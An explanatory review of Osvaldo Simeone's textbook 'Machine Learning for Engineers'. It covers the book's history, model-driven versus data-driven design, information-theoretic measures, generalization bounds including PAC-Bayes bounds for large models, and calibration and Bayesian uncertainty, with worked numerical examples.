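# Osvaldo Simeone's textbook Machine Learning for Engineers

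## What is the book, and why was it written for engineers?

*Machine Learning for Engineers* is a university textbook by Osvaldo Simeone, published by Cambridge University Press in 2022. In machine learning, an engineer supplies examples, and a training procedure uses them to produce an algorithm that does a task. Simeone presents the subject through two older engineering disciplines, signal processing and information theory. Signal processing extracts information from measurements such as sound, images and radio waves. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much information a signal carries and how much uncertainty remains after it arrives.

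Simeone works on information theory and wireless communications as well as machine learning, and many of the book's examples come from radio links. He received his doctorate from Politecnico di Milano in 2005. According to Northeastern University London, where he is now Professor of Information Engineering, he was at the New Jersey Institute of Technology from 2006 to 2017 and at King's College London from 2017 to 2025.

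### From lecture notes to textbook

*Machine Learning for Engineers* began as notes for a course at NJIT. In the preface, Simeone recalls that colleagues and students with engineering backgrounds kept asking him where to start with machine learning, and that he could only reply with a list: one book for a general but dated introduction, others for Bayesian methods, optimization and theory, and many recent papers. He wanted to condense the list into one text that would connect to the courses engineers already take.

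The course was very probably NJIT's *ECE 788*, "Pattern Recognition, Machine Learning and Information Theory". Its seven topics, from linear regression to approximate inference, match Chapters 2 to 8 of Simeone's next publication on the subject, *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2018), in the same order. Simeone intended this monograph of about 230 pages as a compact reference for busy people who might be discouraged by the size of the standard books. NJIT continued to use it after he left New Jersey, and its course page for spring 2022 lists it as the textbook for a course with the same description, taught by another lecturer.

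At King's, Simeone reworked the monograph for a machine learning module, and the revision grew into the textbook *Machine Learning for Engineers* (2022). According to Cambridge University Press's page for the book, the hardback came out on 3 November 2022 and the digital edition on 25 January 2023. The page lists the length as 450 pages, but the printed contents list places the index on page 576, so the textbook is more than twice as long as the monograph.

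Much of the extra length is new material. Simeone counts the chapters on these subjects as completely new: optimization, variational inference (a way of approximating probability calculations that are too hard to do exactly), information-theoretic learning, Bayesian learning, transfer and meta-learning (using what was learned on one task for another), and federated learning (training across several devices without pooling their data). However, the monograph already had a section on Bayesian learning and half a chapter on variational inference. He also added background material, longer discussions of several algorithms, and problems at the ends of most chapters. Coverage of probabilistic graphical models (diagrams that show which random quantities depend on which) shrank from a full chapter in 2018 to about three pages in the closing chapter of the 2022 book.

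Simeone wrote the book for engineers partly because machine learning describes familiar tools in a different vocabulary. Someone trained in signal processing who opens a machine learning text will recognize least squares (fitting a curve by making the squared errors small), gradient descent (improving a solution by small downhill steps), and maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable). But the names, the emphasis, and the level of hype have changed. Simeone adds that older researchers may wonder why a technique they wrote off thirty years ago is back.

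Simeone also had a historical reason for writing the book. In the first chapter of *Machine Learning for Engineers*, he goes back to a 1950 paper on computer chess in which Shannon imagined machines that would design filters, route telephone calls, translate languages and orchestrate melodies. Information theory and the study of learning machines were closely connected then, and Simeone wants to help reconnect them. This explains why the book gives no special status to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Simeone treats it as one very effective way to define and train a class of models, and he often prefers simpler models that let readers see how an idea works.

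### The basic terms, on a spam filter

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and wants a program that sorts new mail. This is supervised learning because every training example comes with the right answer.

The engineer assumes that the 10,000 old emails, with their labels, and next month's mail all come from the same probability distribution, called the *population distribution*. Nobody knows this distribution, but the training data are a sample from it.

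A sample settles nothing about an email that is not in it, unless the engineer assumes something about how emails relate to labels. The usual assumption is a *model class*, the set of candidate rules among which training will choose. Simeone (2018), in *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems*, suggests counting suspicious words and feeding the counts into a formula known as logistic regression. With a single count n, the formula is

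probability of spam = σ(wn + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each choice of the parameters w and b gives one model in the class. The engineer must also choose a training algorithm, such as gradient descent with a certain step size and starting point. The model class and training algorithm together make up the *inductive bias*, the assumptions that the engineer fixes before seeing the data. *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022), a monograph that Simeone co-wrote, defines the term the same way and adds that a bias that fits the problem reduces both the number of examples and the number of training steps needed.

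With w = 1 and b = −2, the formula gives an email with three suspicious words a spam probability of σ(1), or about 0.73. A *soft predictor* outputs that probability, while a *hard predictor* outputs a single answer, here "spam", because 0.73 is more than one half.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For hard predictions, it can be 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. For soft predictions, a common choice is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. If the three-word email was spam, the log-loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if it was legitimate, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. *Training* searches the model class for parameters that make the average loss on the 10,000 emails (the training loss) small. The engineer wants a small expected loss on new mail (the population loss), and a filter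 that achieves this *generalizes*.

A model can be trained by *frequentist learning*, which picks one value for each parameter, or by *Bayesian learning*, which keeps a probability distribution over the parameters and averages the predictions. Suppose that, given the data, w is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, and b is −2 in both cases. For the three-word email, the first setting gives a spam probability of 0.73 and the second gives σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. A frequentist who keeps only the more likely setting reports 0.73, while the Bayesian average is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.38, or about 0.59. Both methods classify the email as spam, but the Bayesian prediction is much less certain because it includes the second plausible setting, which would classify the email as not spam.

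### Two ways to design a radio link

Engineers have long designed algorithms without machine learning. Simeone opens the book by contrasting their usual method, which he calls model-driven, with the data-driven method of machine learning. He applies both to the same problem, sending bits reliably over a wireless link.

In model-driven design, the engineer first consults experts or the literature, or takes measurements, to learn how radio waves travel from the transmitter to the receiver. This gives a mathematical model relating the currents in the transmitting antennas to those in the receiving antennas. Simeone calls such a model white-box because its quantities have physical counterparts. For example, the relation may depend on the number and type of obstacles in the way. The engineer then looks for two algorithms, an encoder that turns bits into antenna currents and a decoder that turns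 received currents back into bits. The best pair minimizes the average number of wrongly decoded bits within a limit on the transmitter's power. If the engineer can solve this problem, the solution is provably optimal, provided the model is correct.

If the setting is new and there is no money for measurements or experts, the engineer can still assume that some broad class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, contains a good encoder and a good decoder. This assumption is the inductive bias, and it may be supported by experience with similar problems or by trial and error. The engineer sends signals over the real channel, records what arrives, and trains on the recordings, which may yield one neural network for the transmitter and another for the receiver. These networks are black boxes whose internal parts need not correspond to physical features such as obstacles or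 reflections. The engineer has no theorem for predicting how well they will work and can only estimate their error rate on new data. That estimate is useful only if the data resemble the conditions in which the link will operate.

Both kinds of guarantee are therefore conditional, but the physical model's conditions are easier to check. An engineer can go through the model's assumptions one by one and ask where each fails. It is harder to tell whether a data set covers everything the link will meet, and the test results will not show the effect of a rare condition missing from the recordings. In exchange, the data-driven method saves time and money when data are cheaper to collect than a model is to build, and it sometimes yields an algorithm that is simpler to run.

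Most real designs lie somewhere between the two. Simeone insists that knowledge of the problem should guide the choice of model class, even when engineers know too little to build a full model. For example, an animal's position in a picture doesn't affect whether it is a cat or a dog, so an engineer can restrict the class to functions whose output stays the same when the image shifts. He credits part of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to the symmetries its designers built into the model class. In his 2018 tutorial on communication systems, Simeone describes designs that combine the two approaches more closely, such as a trained component that corrects for hardware imperfections, followed by a conventional decoder.

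### When to use machine learning

Chapter 1 ends with a checklist. Simeone has the engineer ask five things in order:

1. Is there a model deficit or an algorithm deficit? With a model deficit, nobody has a physics-based model of the problem. With an algorithm deficit, a model exists, but good algorithms based on it are unknown or too complex to implement. If there is neither, the conventional method is the one to use.
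2. Are there enough data, or can the engineer collect them?
3. Is the phenomenon stationary, meaning that it stays the same for long enough to gather data, train, and use the result?
4. Can the application do without performance guarantees that rest on a model?
5. Are black-box answers acceptable?

Simeone also writes the list as a short program of five nested conditions, which reaches "apply machine learning" only if all five are met. The book thus advises against using machine learning when the application requires model-based guarantees or an explanation of how the system reached its decision.

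Designing a decoder for a satellite link that distorts signals in a strongly nonlinear way is an example of an algorithm deficit. Engineers have good models of such channels, but the optimal decoder tends to need too much computation. They can easily get data by transmitting known messages or simulating them. Stationarity depends on the link. If the channel changes faster than engineers can collect data and retrain, machine learning is unsuitable unless the trained system also learns to estimate the channel as it goes. Interpretability is rarely an obstacle, because few people ask why a receiver decoded a given bit as a 1.

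The question about guarantees is awkward because the nested program, read literally, rejects the decoder if its buyer wants assurance backed by a model. Simeone was more permissive in the tutorial. Under an algorithm deficit, he wrote, the engineer can test the trained decoder in simulation against the trusted physical model, and the resulting figures may be assurance enough. This isn't possible under a model deficit. His example is a biological communication link, which has no established channel model. A decoder trained on it is only as reliable as the data are representative, so a strict reliability requirement may rule out machine learning altogether. Predicting which videos to store close to a network's users also involves a model deficit, because no reliable equations describe human behavior, but a wrong guess does little harm.

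The checklist has two weaknesses in practice. First, stationarity and interpretability are matters of degree, and Simeone words his questions accordingly, but the program allows only yes or no answers. Second, the program has no "else". If an engineer lacks a physical model but must provide hard guarantees, the conventional method is unavailable and machine learning is deemed unsuitable. Perhaps nobody should build such a system yet, but readers have to draw that conclusion themselves.

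Simeone's earlier lists were longer, with eight criteria in the 2018 monograph, which he took from another publication, and six in the tutorial. He dropped the conditions that a task should not require long chains of reasoning, common sense or physical dexterity. The condition about reasoning has aged badly, so the shorter list has held up better. He also added the opening question about deficits, which is the most useful of the five to an engineer because it makes the conventional method the default and requires a justification for using machine learning instead.

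### Harmful uses

Simeone notes on the first page of the opening chapter that governments use machine learning to decide visa applications, courts to rule on bail, banks to grant or refuse credit, and companies to choose whom to hire. He then says that some of these uses do not work and that some are hard to justify morally. He writes that face recognition based on machine learning is notorious for inaccuracy and bias, and that tools that pick out suspects, score borrowers or select job candidates have been widely reported to produce unfair results. He also mentions the "algorithm" (the quotation marks are his) that the British government used to predict students' marks in 2020, which was a single, badly conceived formula.

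He uses these cases to distinguish designing a technically sound data-driven system from making sure that its use benefits society. The book is about the technical problem, and he says engineers need to work with regulators and social scientists on legal and ethical rules to address the social one.

The two problems are harder to separate than that statement suggests, though it fairly describes what a technical textbook can do. In his earlier monograph, Simeone pointed out that the "true" distribution depends in practice on how people collect the data. His example is a system that learns to rate the beauty of faces from human rankings. If racial prejudice shaped the rankings, it is part of the population distribution, and a predictor with the smallest possible population loss will reproduce it. More data of the same kind would not help. Someone had to decide whose judgments would count as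 the right answers, and that decision is both technical and ethical. None of the five questions in the checklist covers that decision; the one about data is about whether there are enough.

Simeone is blunter about failures of method. In the reading suggestions at the end of the chapter, he warns that researchers have incentives to publish exaggerated results. He tells readers to ask whether an experiment is reproducible and whether its data represent the real world or were chosen to make a technique look good. His example is the diagnosis of COVID-19, for which hundreds of published success stories had produced no effective AI tool by the time he wrote.

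### The order of the chapters, and the readers

The book's fifteen chapters are divided into five parts. Most chapters start from something earlier chapters had to assume or leave out. Part I contains the opening chapter and a review of probability and linear algebra.

Part II (Chapters 3 to 7) contains the core of the book. Simeone begins with the ideal case in which the engineer knows the population distribution and can calculate predictions without having to learn. He uses this case as a benchmark and to introduce the information-theoretic measures that appear in later chapters. In Chapter 4, the distribution is unknown and the engineer has only data, so the problem becomes one of supervised learning. The examples there are simple enough to solve with a formula or a short computation. Chapter 5 presents optimization methods for harder problems, and Chapter 6 applies them to classifiers,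 including neural networks. Chapter 7 covers unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, and recasts many of its tasks as supervised problems.

Part III is more advanced. Chapter 8 covers how many examples learning requires, and Chapter 9 extends the probability models beyond the two standard distributions used in earlier chapters. Chapter 10 deals with Bayesian calculations that are too large to carry out exactly. Chapter 11 presents the methods so far as ways of optimizing information measures, then introduces generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce artificial data while another tries to distinguish them from real data. Chapter 12 covers Bayesian learning itself and whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted.

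The first three parts of the book assume one task, one pool of data, and the same conditions in training and in use. Part IV relaxes these assumptions, with Chapter 13 on learning across several tasks and Chapter 14 on federated learning. Part V is a single short chapter on subjects the main text does not cover, including causality, adversarial attacks and quantum machine learning.

Simeone wrote the book for students, engineers and researchers with a background in probability and signal processing. Cambridge University Press asks only for a basic understanding of probability and linear algebra, and recommends the book to engineering students of every discipline. Chapter 2 reviews the mathematics, so a mechanical or civil engineer could follow the argument, but the book motivates its material by drawing on courses in estimation and communications that such a reader may not have taken. The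 style is informal for a mathematical text. Simeone avoids the theorem-proof format, gives short proofs of only the main results, and keeps the examples small enough to program in MATLAB or Python without specialized libraries.

Simeone suggests two courses based on the book. The graduate course selects topics from Chapter 7 and from Parts III and IV. The undergraduate course, which he was teaching at King's when he wrote the preface, covers all of the first six chapters and some of the seventh. Students who take only the undergraduate course learn to train a classifier and test it on new data, but they don't reach the chapters on Bayesian learning and on how many examples learning needs.

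## How does the book derive learning from probability, and what does it say about generalization?

Before turning to learning, Simeone works out the best possible predictions for a known population distribution. Engineers need this benchmark to judge a predictor because some errors are unavoidable. A predictor that is wrong 15% of the time may still be as good as any predictor can be.

### Prediction with a known distribution

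Suppose a radio link sends a bit t, and the receiver gets a bit x that noise may have flipped. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| x = 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When x is 0, the sent bit was 1 with probability 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. When x is 1, that probability is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. A hard predictor makes the fewest errors by choosing the more probable value, which here means guessing t = x. This guess is wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. No receiver that uses only x can do better, however much data its designer collects.

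The best hard predictor depends on the loss. If missing a 1 carries ten times the loss of wrongly reporting one, the receiver should report 1 even when x is 0, because the expected loss is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for reporting 0. In an example from Simeone's 2018 monograph, t equals x with probability 0.8 and −x otherwise. The best guess is x if only exact hits count, but 0.6x under squared error.

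A soft predictor avoids this dependence. It outputs the probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, and anyone can work out the best hard prediction from them once the loss function is known.

### Entropy, divergence and free energy

The best soft predictor for the link has an expected log-loss of about 0.413 nats, which is the *conditional entropy* of t given x. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A receiver with a broken antenna cannot observe x, so its best prediction is to give the value 1 its overall probability of 0.45. Its expected log-loss is 0.688 nats, the *entropy* of t. The difference, 0.275 nats, is the *mutual information*, the amount of uncertainty about t that x removes.

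Two more quantities describe predictors that are not optimal. If the true distribution is p and the predictor uses q, then

- the cross entropy H(p‖q) is the expected value of −ln q(t), which is the log-loss the predictor actually suffers;
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the cross entropy minus the entropy of p, which is the avoidable part of that loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

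An overconfident receiver that reports 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0.1 and 0.8 makes the same hard decisions and has the same 15% error rate. But its expected log-loss is 0.699 nats, which is 0.287 above the minimum and slightly worse than that of the receiver with the broken antenna. Simeone notes that with more than two possible outcomes, the log-loss is the only loss, apart from rescaled versions of it, that depends just on the probability assigned to the actual outcome and always makes honest reporting optimal.

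*Free energy*, a term from physics, helps when the engineer cannot calculate the right probabilities directly. Suppose the receiver sees x = 1 and knows the joint probabilities 0.10 and 0.40 but not their sum. Here the sum is trivial, but a model with many hidden variables may have too many terms to add up. The engineer picks a trial distribution q over t and computes

free energy = expected value of −ln p(x, t) under q, minus the entropy of q.

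If q gives each value of t probability one half, the free energy is 1.609 − 0.693 = 0.916. If q is the correct distribution, 0.2 and 0.8, the free energy falls to its minimum of 0.693, which is −ln 0.5, the log-loss of the observation x = 1. In general, the free energy equals −ln p(x) plus the KL divergence from q to the correct distribution of t given x. The engineer can therefore find the correct distribution by minimizing the free energy, which does not require the difficult sum.

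Several of the book's later methods minimize the free energy over a distribution q of hidden quantities. *Expectation maximization* trains models with hidden variables, such as the unknown group to which each data point belongs. It alternates between updating q for the current parameters and updating the parameters for the current q. Neither step can raise the free energy, so the training log-loss never goes up, although the method may stop at a solution that is only locally best. *Variational inference* limits q to a manageable family of distributions and uses the best approximation in that family. In Bayesian learning, the hidden quantities are the model parameters, and the minimizing q is the distribution over which the predictor averages. In the preface, Simeone calls the free energy the most notable of the information measures that the book's methods optimize.

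### From log-loss to maximum likelihood and regularization

An engineer who doesn't know the population distribution cannot compute an expected log-loss, but can average the log-loss over N training examples:

training log-loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(t₁|x₁, θ) + … + ln p(t_N|x_N, θ)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so minimizing this average maximizes the probability that the model gives to the observed labels as a whole. That is maximum likelihood. As N grows, the average approaches the cross entropy between the population distribution and the model. The entropy part of it does not depend on θ, so maximum likelihood in effect looks for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the model assumes Gaussian noise of fixed size, the log-loss becomes the squared error plus a constant, and maximum likelihood becomes least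 squares.

With few data, maximum likelihood can give very poor estimates. Suppose the designer of the radio link records ten transmissions with x = 0, and t is 0 in all of them. Maximum likelihood sets θ, the probability that t = 1 when x = 0, to zero, so the log-loss is infinite the first time a 1 arrives. A *prior*, a distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data, prevents this. In maximum a posteriori (MAP) learning, the designer adds −ln(prior) to the total log-loss and minimizes the sum. With a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ), which treats extreme values as unlikely, the estimate becomes 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with a true value of 0.1.

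Simeone shows the same problem in the monograph by fitting polynomials to ten noisy points from a sine wave. The straight line misses the shape. The cubic comes close to the sine wave, and its largest coefficient has a magnitude of about 36. The ninth-degree polynomial *overfits*. It follows the training points so closely that it predicts badly between them, and its huge coefficients, some of which exceed a million, are a symptom of this.

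A Gaussian prior centered on zero makes huge coefficients improbable. Its negative logarithm is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, so MAP learning minimizes

average squared error + (λ/N) × (sum of squared coefficients),

where λ is larger when the prior is narrower or the data are noisier. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and it is a form of *regularization*, the general name for methods that reduce overfitting during training. A prior with a sharper peak at zero, the Laplace distribution, leads instead to a penalty on absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Because of the factor 1/N, either penalty matters less as data accumulate.

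### Validation and the parts of the loss

The engineer cannot use training loss to choose the degree, because a higher degree always fits the training points at least as well. Engineers usually use *validation* instead, holding back some of the data, training each candidate on the rest, and comparing their losses on the held-back part. If data are scarce, the engineer can split them into k parts, hold back each part in turn, and average the k results. The chosen candidate's validation loss slightly underestimates its loss on new data, since the engineer chose the candidate for its low validation loss. An unbiased final estimate requires a third set of data, the test set, which plays no part in any earlier choice.

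Simeone divides the population loss of a trained model into three parts:

population loss = minimum loss + bias + estimation error.

The minimum loss is what the Chapter 3 predictor would achieve with full knowledge of the distribution. In the sine-wave example it is 0.1, the variance of the noise. The bias is the extra loss of the best model in the class, such as the best possible straight line. The estimation error is the further loss from training on limited data, which did not find that best model. More data reduce only the estimation error, so straight lines fitted to a sine wave cannot achieve a loss below the minimum loss plus the bias. Ninth-degree polynomials fitted to ten points suffer mainly from estimation error. In Simeone's simulations, the lower degree does better with few data and the higher degree with many.

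### Double descent

This division suggests that a larger model class should reduce the bias but increase the estimation error, so the population loss should fall and then rise as the class grows. Simeone spends about two pages on departures from this trade-off, including *double descent*, in which the loss falls, rises, and then falls again.

The peak occurs near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, as Simeone's ninth-degree polynomial does with ten coefficients and ten data points. Only one such polynomial passes through all the data points, so training produces it however wildly it swings. With more parameters than data points, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the result depends on which one the training algorithm selects. In linear models, least squares can select the one with the smallest coefficients. *Deep Learning is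 Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) extends this explanation to neural networks. As a network grows, settings that fit the data in a simple way make up a larger share of all the settings that fit, which makes them easier to find in training. Wilson also traces the phenomenon to at least 1989, thirty years before the paper that made it famous.

Double descent contradicts the assumption that estimation error must grow as the model class gets larger. A larger class contains more bad models, but training may still be more likely to end at a good one. The division into three parts still holds because it is simple arithmetic.

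In Wilson's polynomial example, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on each higher power did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-degree polynomial, on three problems and at every data size. The Gaussian prior in Simeone's monograph penalizes all the coefficients equally. Wilson attributes the standard textbook result that the data favor a polynomial of middling degree to priors of this kind, and the monograph reproduces that result.

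*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases and points to later work that found curves with any number of peaks. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that about 95% of double descent is understood. The rest is a separate question of when fitting the noise in the training data is harmful and when it is harmless, which was still open outside least squares.

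### How many examples are enough?

In Chapter 8, Simeone uses *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning theory to examine how many examples learning requires, whereas validation measures how well a model works after the data are collected. A training algorithm meets the PAC condition if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model it produces has a population loss within ε of the best in the model class. This must hold for every possible population distribution, which makes the guarantee very general but also pessimistic.

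For a finite class H of |H| classifiers, Simeone proves in the monograph that the following number of examples is enough, provided training picks the classifier with the fewest training errors:

N = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

The proof has three steps. First, by Hoeffding's inequality, any single classifier's training error rate differs from its population error rate by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−Nε²/2). Second, training might pick any classifier in the class, including one that looks good by luck, so all of their training error rates must be accurate at once. The probability that at least one is inaccurate is at most |H| times the bound for a single classifier, and setting this product equal to δ gives the formula. Third, the chosen classifier's training error rate is no higher than that of the truly best classifier, and both rates are within ε/2 of their population values. The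 chosen classifier's population error rate is therefore at most ε higher than the best one's.

With 1,000 classifiers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2,120 examples. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the number, to 8,478. Enlarging the class to a million classifiers, with ε still at 0.1, raises it only to 3,501. An engineer who has already trained a classifier needs only 185 fresh test examples to measure its error rate to within 0.1 with the same confidence, because there is just one classifier to check.

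The formula does not work for parameters that can take any value, since the class is then infinite. Rounding the parameters makes the class finite, but the result then depends on the precision. If the engineer stores the two parameters of the earlier spam filter as 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible filters and the formula gives 9,611 emails, just under the 10,000 available. With 64-bit numbers it gives 18,483, although the filters are practically the same.

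The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* solves this problem by measuring a class by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, instead of by its number of members. The spam filter has a VC dimension of 2 because it can give any two different word counts any labels, but with three counts it can never mark the lowest and highest as spam and the middle one as legitimate. The number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, and no training algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

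For linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but for other models the two can differ greatly. Simeone gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when sin(wx) is positive. It has one parameter, w, but a large enough w makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no amount of data guarantees learning with this class.

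### Bounds for large neural networks

Large neural networks are in a similar position. Experiments from 2016 showed that networks could fit images with random labels, and that the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real. A class that can fit any labels on N examples has a VC dimension of at least N, so the theory's bound on the error from N examples is useless. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because it may, for example, guarantee only that the error rate is below 300%. As Wilson points out, the VC dimension depends on the whole class and not on which of its members training tends to choose.

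*PAC Bayes* bounds take the choice into account. Before seeing the data, the engineer gives each model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple relative of these bounds holds for all models at once with probability 1 − δ:

population loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)].

A model with a large prior weight receives a small penalty, however many other models the class contains. Full PAC Bayes bounds apply to a distribution Q over models and replace ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between Q and the prior. They therefore combine a training loss with a KL term, as the free energy does in Bayesian learning. Simeone introduces PAC Bayes in Chapter 8 and returns to it in Chapter 12, in the section on reasons for Bayesian learning.

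One useful prior gives more weight to models that compress into smaller files. For a network with a million parameters, trained on 100,000 examples with δ = 0.05, storing every parameter at 32 bits gives a penalty of about 10.5, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same network can be compressed to 1,000 bytes without changing its predictions, the penalty is only about 0.17, because the shorter description reflects how simple the network is.

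Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks date from 2017, and Wilson cites a later bound of 16.6% on the error rate of a network with millions of parameters, for a standard set of small images. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that such bounds usually hold for a compressed or randomized version of the network, not the one people use.

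Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied the approach to language models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. In a typical case, they calculated that the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the population loss is at most about 3.8. This bound is well below the 11 or so nats of random guessing, but it is still loose. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.14, and 3.8 nats to about 0.02. The bound covers only next-token prediction, not the quality of whole texts.

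Other researchers have since derived PAC-Bayes bounds for later stages of a language model's development and use. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the choice of prompts, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its bounds only require compressing the change from the original model, and that change is much smaller than the model.

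Better compression gives tighter bounds. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the training process instead of the finished parameters. A "student" model proposes texts, and a "teacher" model trained on real data picks which of them the student learns from. Anyone with the same starting model and random numbers can rebuild the student from the list of picks alone. Recording each pick takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the list stays short when their predictions are similar. For models with up to billions of parameters, this gave tighter bounds than storing each parameter in 4 bits, even on the generous assumption that such rounding doesn't make the model any less accurate. The bounds also improved as the models grew, whereas classical bounds get worse.

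The same calculation predicts overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass through the data. The guarantee applies only to the student model, not the teacher, and computing it requires running the full two-model training. The method also counts information that a model learned and later forgot, so the true complexity may be lower than the estimate.

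## How does the book treat calibration and uncertainty?

The bounds in Chapter 8 concern a model's average loss over all future cases, but an engineer acting on a single prediction also needs to know how far to trust it. Simeone takes up this problem in Chapter 12, *Bayesian Learning*, which fills the last 50 pages of Part III. He begins with frequentist learning and the calibration of its predictions, then introduces the Bayesian alternative.

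### Calibration

*Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022), which Simeone co-wrote, uses the example of a radio choosing the best of four channels to show why accuracy is not enough. One predictor gives the channels probabilities of 90%, 2%, 5% and 3%, and another gives them 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Both favor the first channel, but a radio relying on the less certain predictor may do better to stay silent than to risk interfering with licensed users. The radio can act on the probabilities only if they match how often the predictor is right.

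A predictor's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely answer. The predictor is *well calibrated* if, for every value π between 0 and 1,

probability that the answer is right, given a confidence of π = π.

Engineers check this on test data by grouping the predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

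Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. In the radio link from the previous section, the overconfident receiver always reports a confidence of 0.99 but is right 85% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.14. The best receiver has the same accuracy and no calibration error. The receiver with the broken antenna always guesses 0 with a confidence of 0.55 and is right 55% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

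Frequentist learning tends to produce overconfident models when data are scarce, because it ignores other parameter settings that fit the data almost equally well. Engineers can use validation data to rescale the model's confidence levels after training. Cohen and colleagues caution that this correction can overfit the validation data and that its success depends on how good the original model was.

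### Averaging over models

Bayesian learning starts from a prior p(θ) and uses the training data D to compute the *posterior* p(θ|D), which is proportional to the prior times the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the data. The prediction is then

p(t|x, D) = average of p(t|x, θ) over the posterior p(θ|D).

If a coin lands heads on all three tosses, maximum likelihood sets the probability of heads, θ, to 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior density is 4θ³, and its mean, the Bayesian prediction, is 0.8. MAP learning with the same prior still gives 1, because 4θ³ is highest at θ = 1, so the lower prediction comes from averaging over θ, not from the prior alone. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, and after 300 heads in 300 tosses the Bayesian prediction is 0.997.

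### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If two equally probable models both give 0.5, the outcome is random as far as anyone can tell from the input, and more training data will not reduce this *aleatoric* uncertainty. If one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but only because the engineer doesn't know which model is right. More data can reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty.

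Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe a way to separate the two:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats in both cases. When both models give 0.5, their own entropies are also 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero. When they give 0.99 and 0.01, each has an entropy of only 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 nats are epistemic. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome, which measures how much the outcome would reveal about which model is right. For the three-word email in the first section, one setting of the spam filter had a probability of 0.6 and gave 0.73, and the other had a probability of 0.4 and gave 0.38. The averaged prediction of 0.59 has an entropy of 0.68 nats,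 of which only about 0.06 are epistemic, so an engineer who knew the right setting would still have most of the uncertainty about that email.

Simeone and Romano point out that the measure is meaningful only if the prior and the model class are well specified, because it reflects disagreement among the models under consideration, which may all give the same wrong prediction.

### Six reasons for Bayesian learning

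Simeone gives six reasons for using Bayesian learning:

1. It quantifies epistemic uncertainty and can detect inputs unlike the training data.
2. It is robust to overfitting and allows a choice between models without validation.
3. It is optimal if the model is well specified.
4. It minimizes a bound on the population loss, even if the model is misspecified.
5. It makes online learning, from data that arrive over time, easier.
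6. It makes active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to collect, easier.

Online learning is the simplest case, because the posterior after one observation can serve as the prior for the next. If the fourth toss of the coin is tails, the predicted probability of heads falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the calculation needs only the old posterior and the new toss. The method works perfectly only if the posterior is exact. If the engineer has to approximate it, errors can build up over successive updates.

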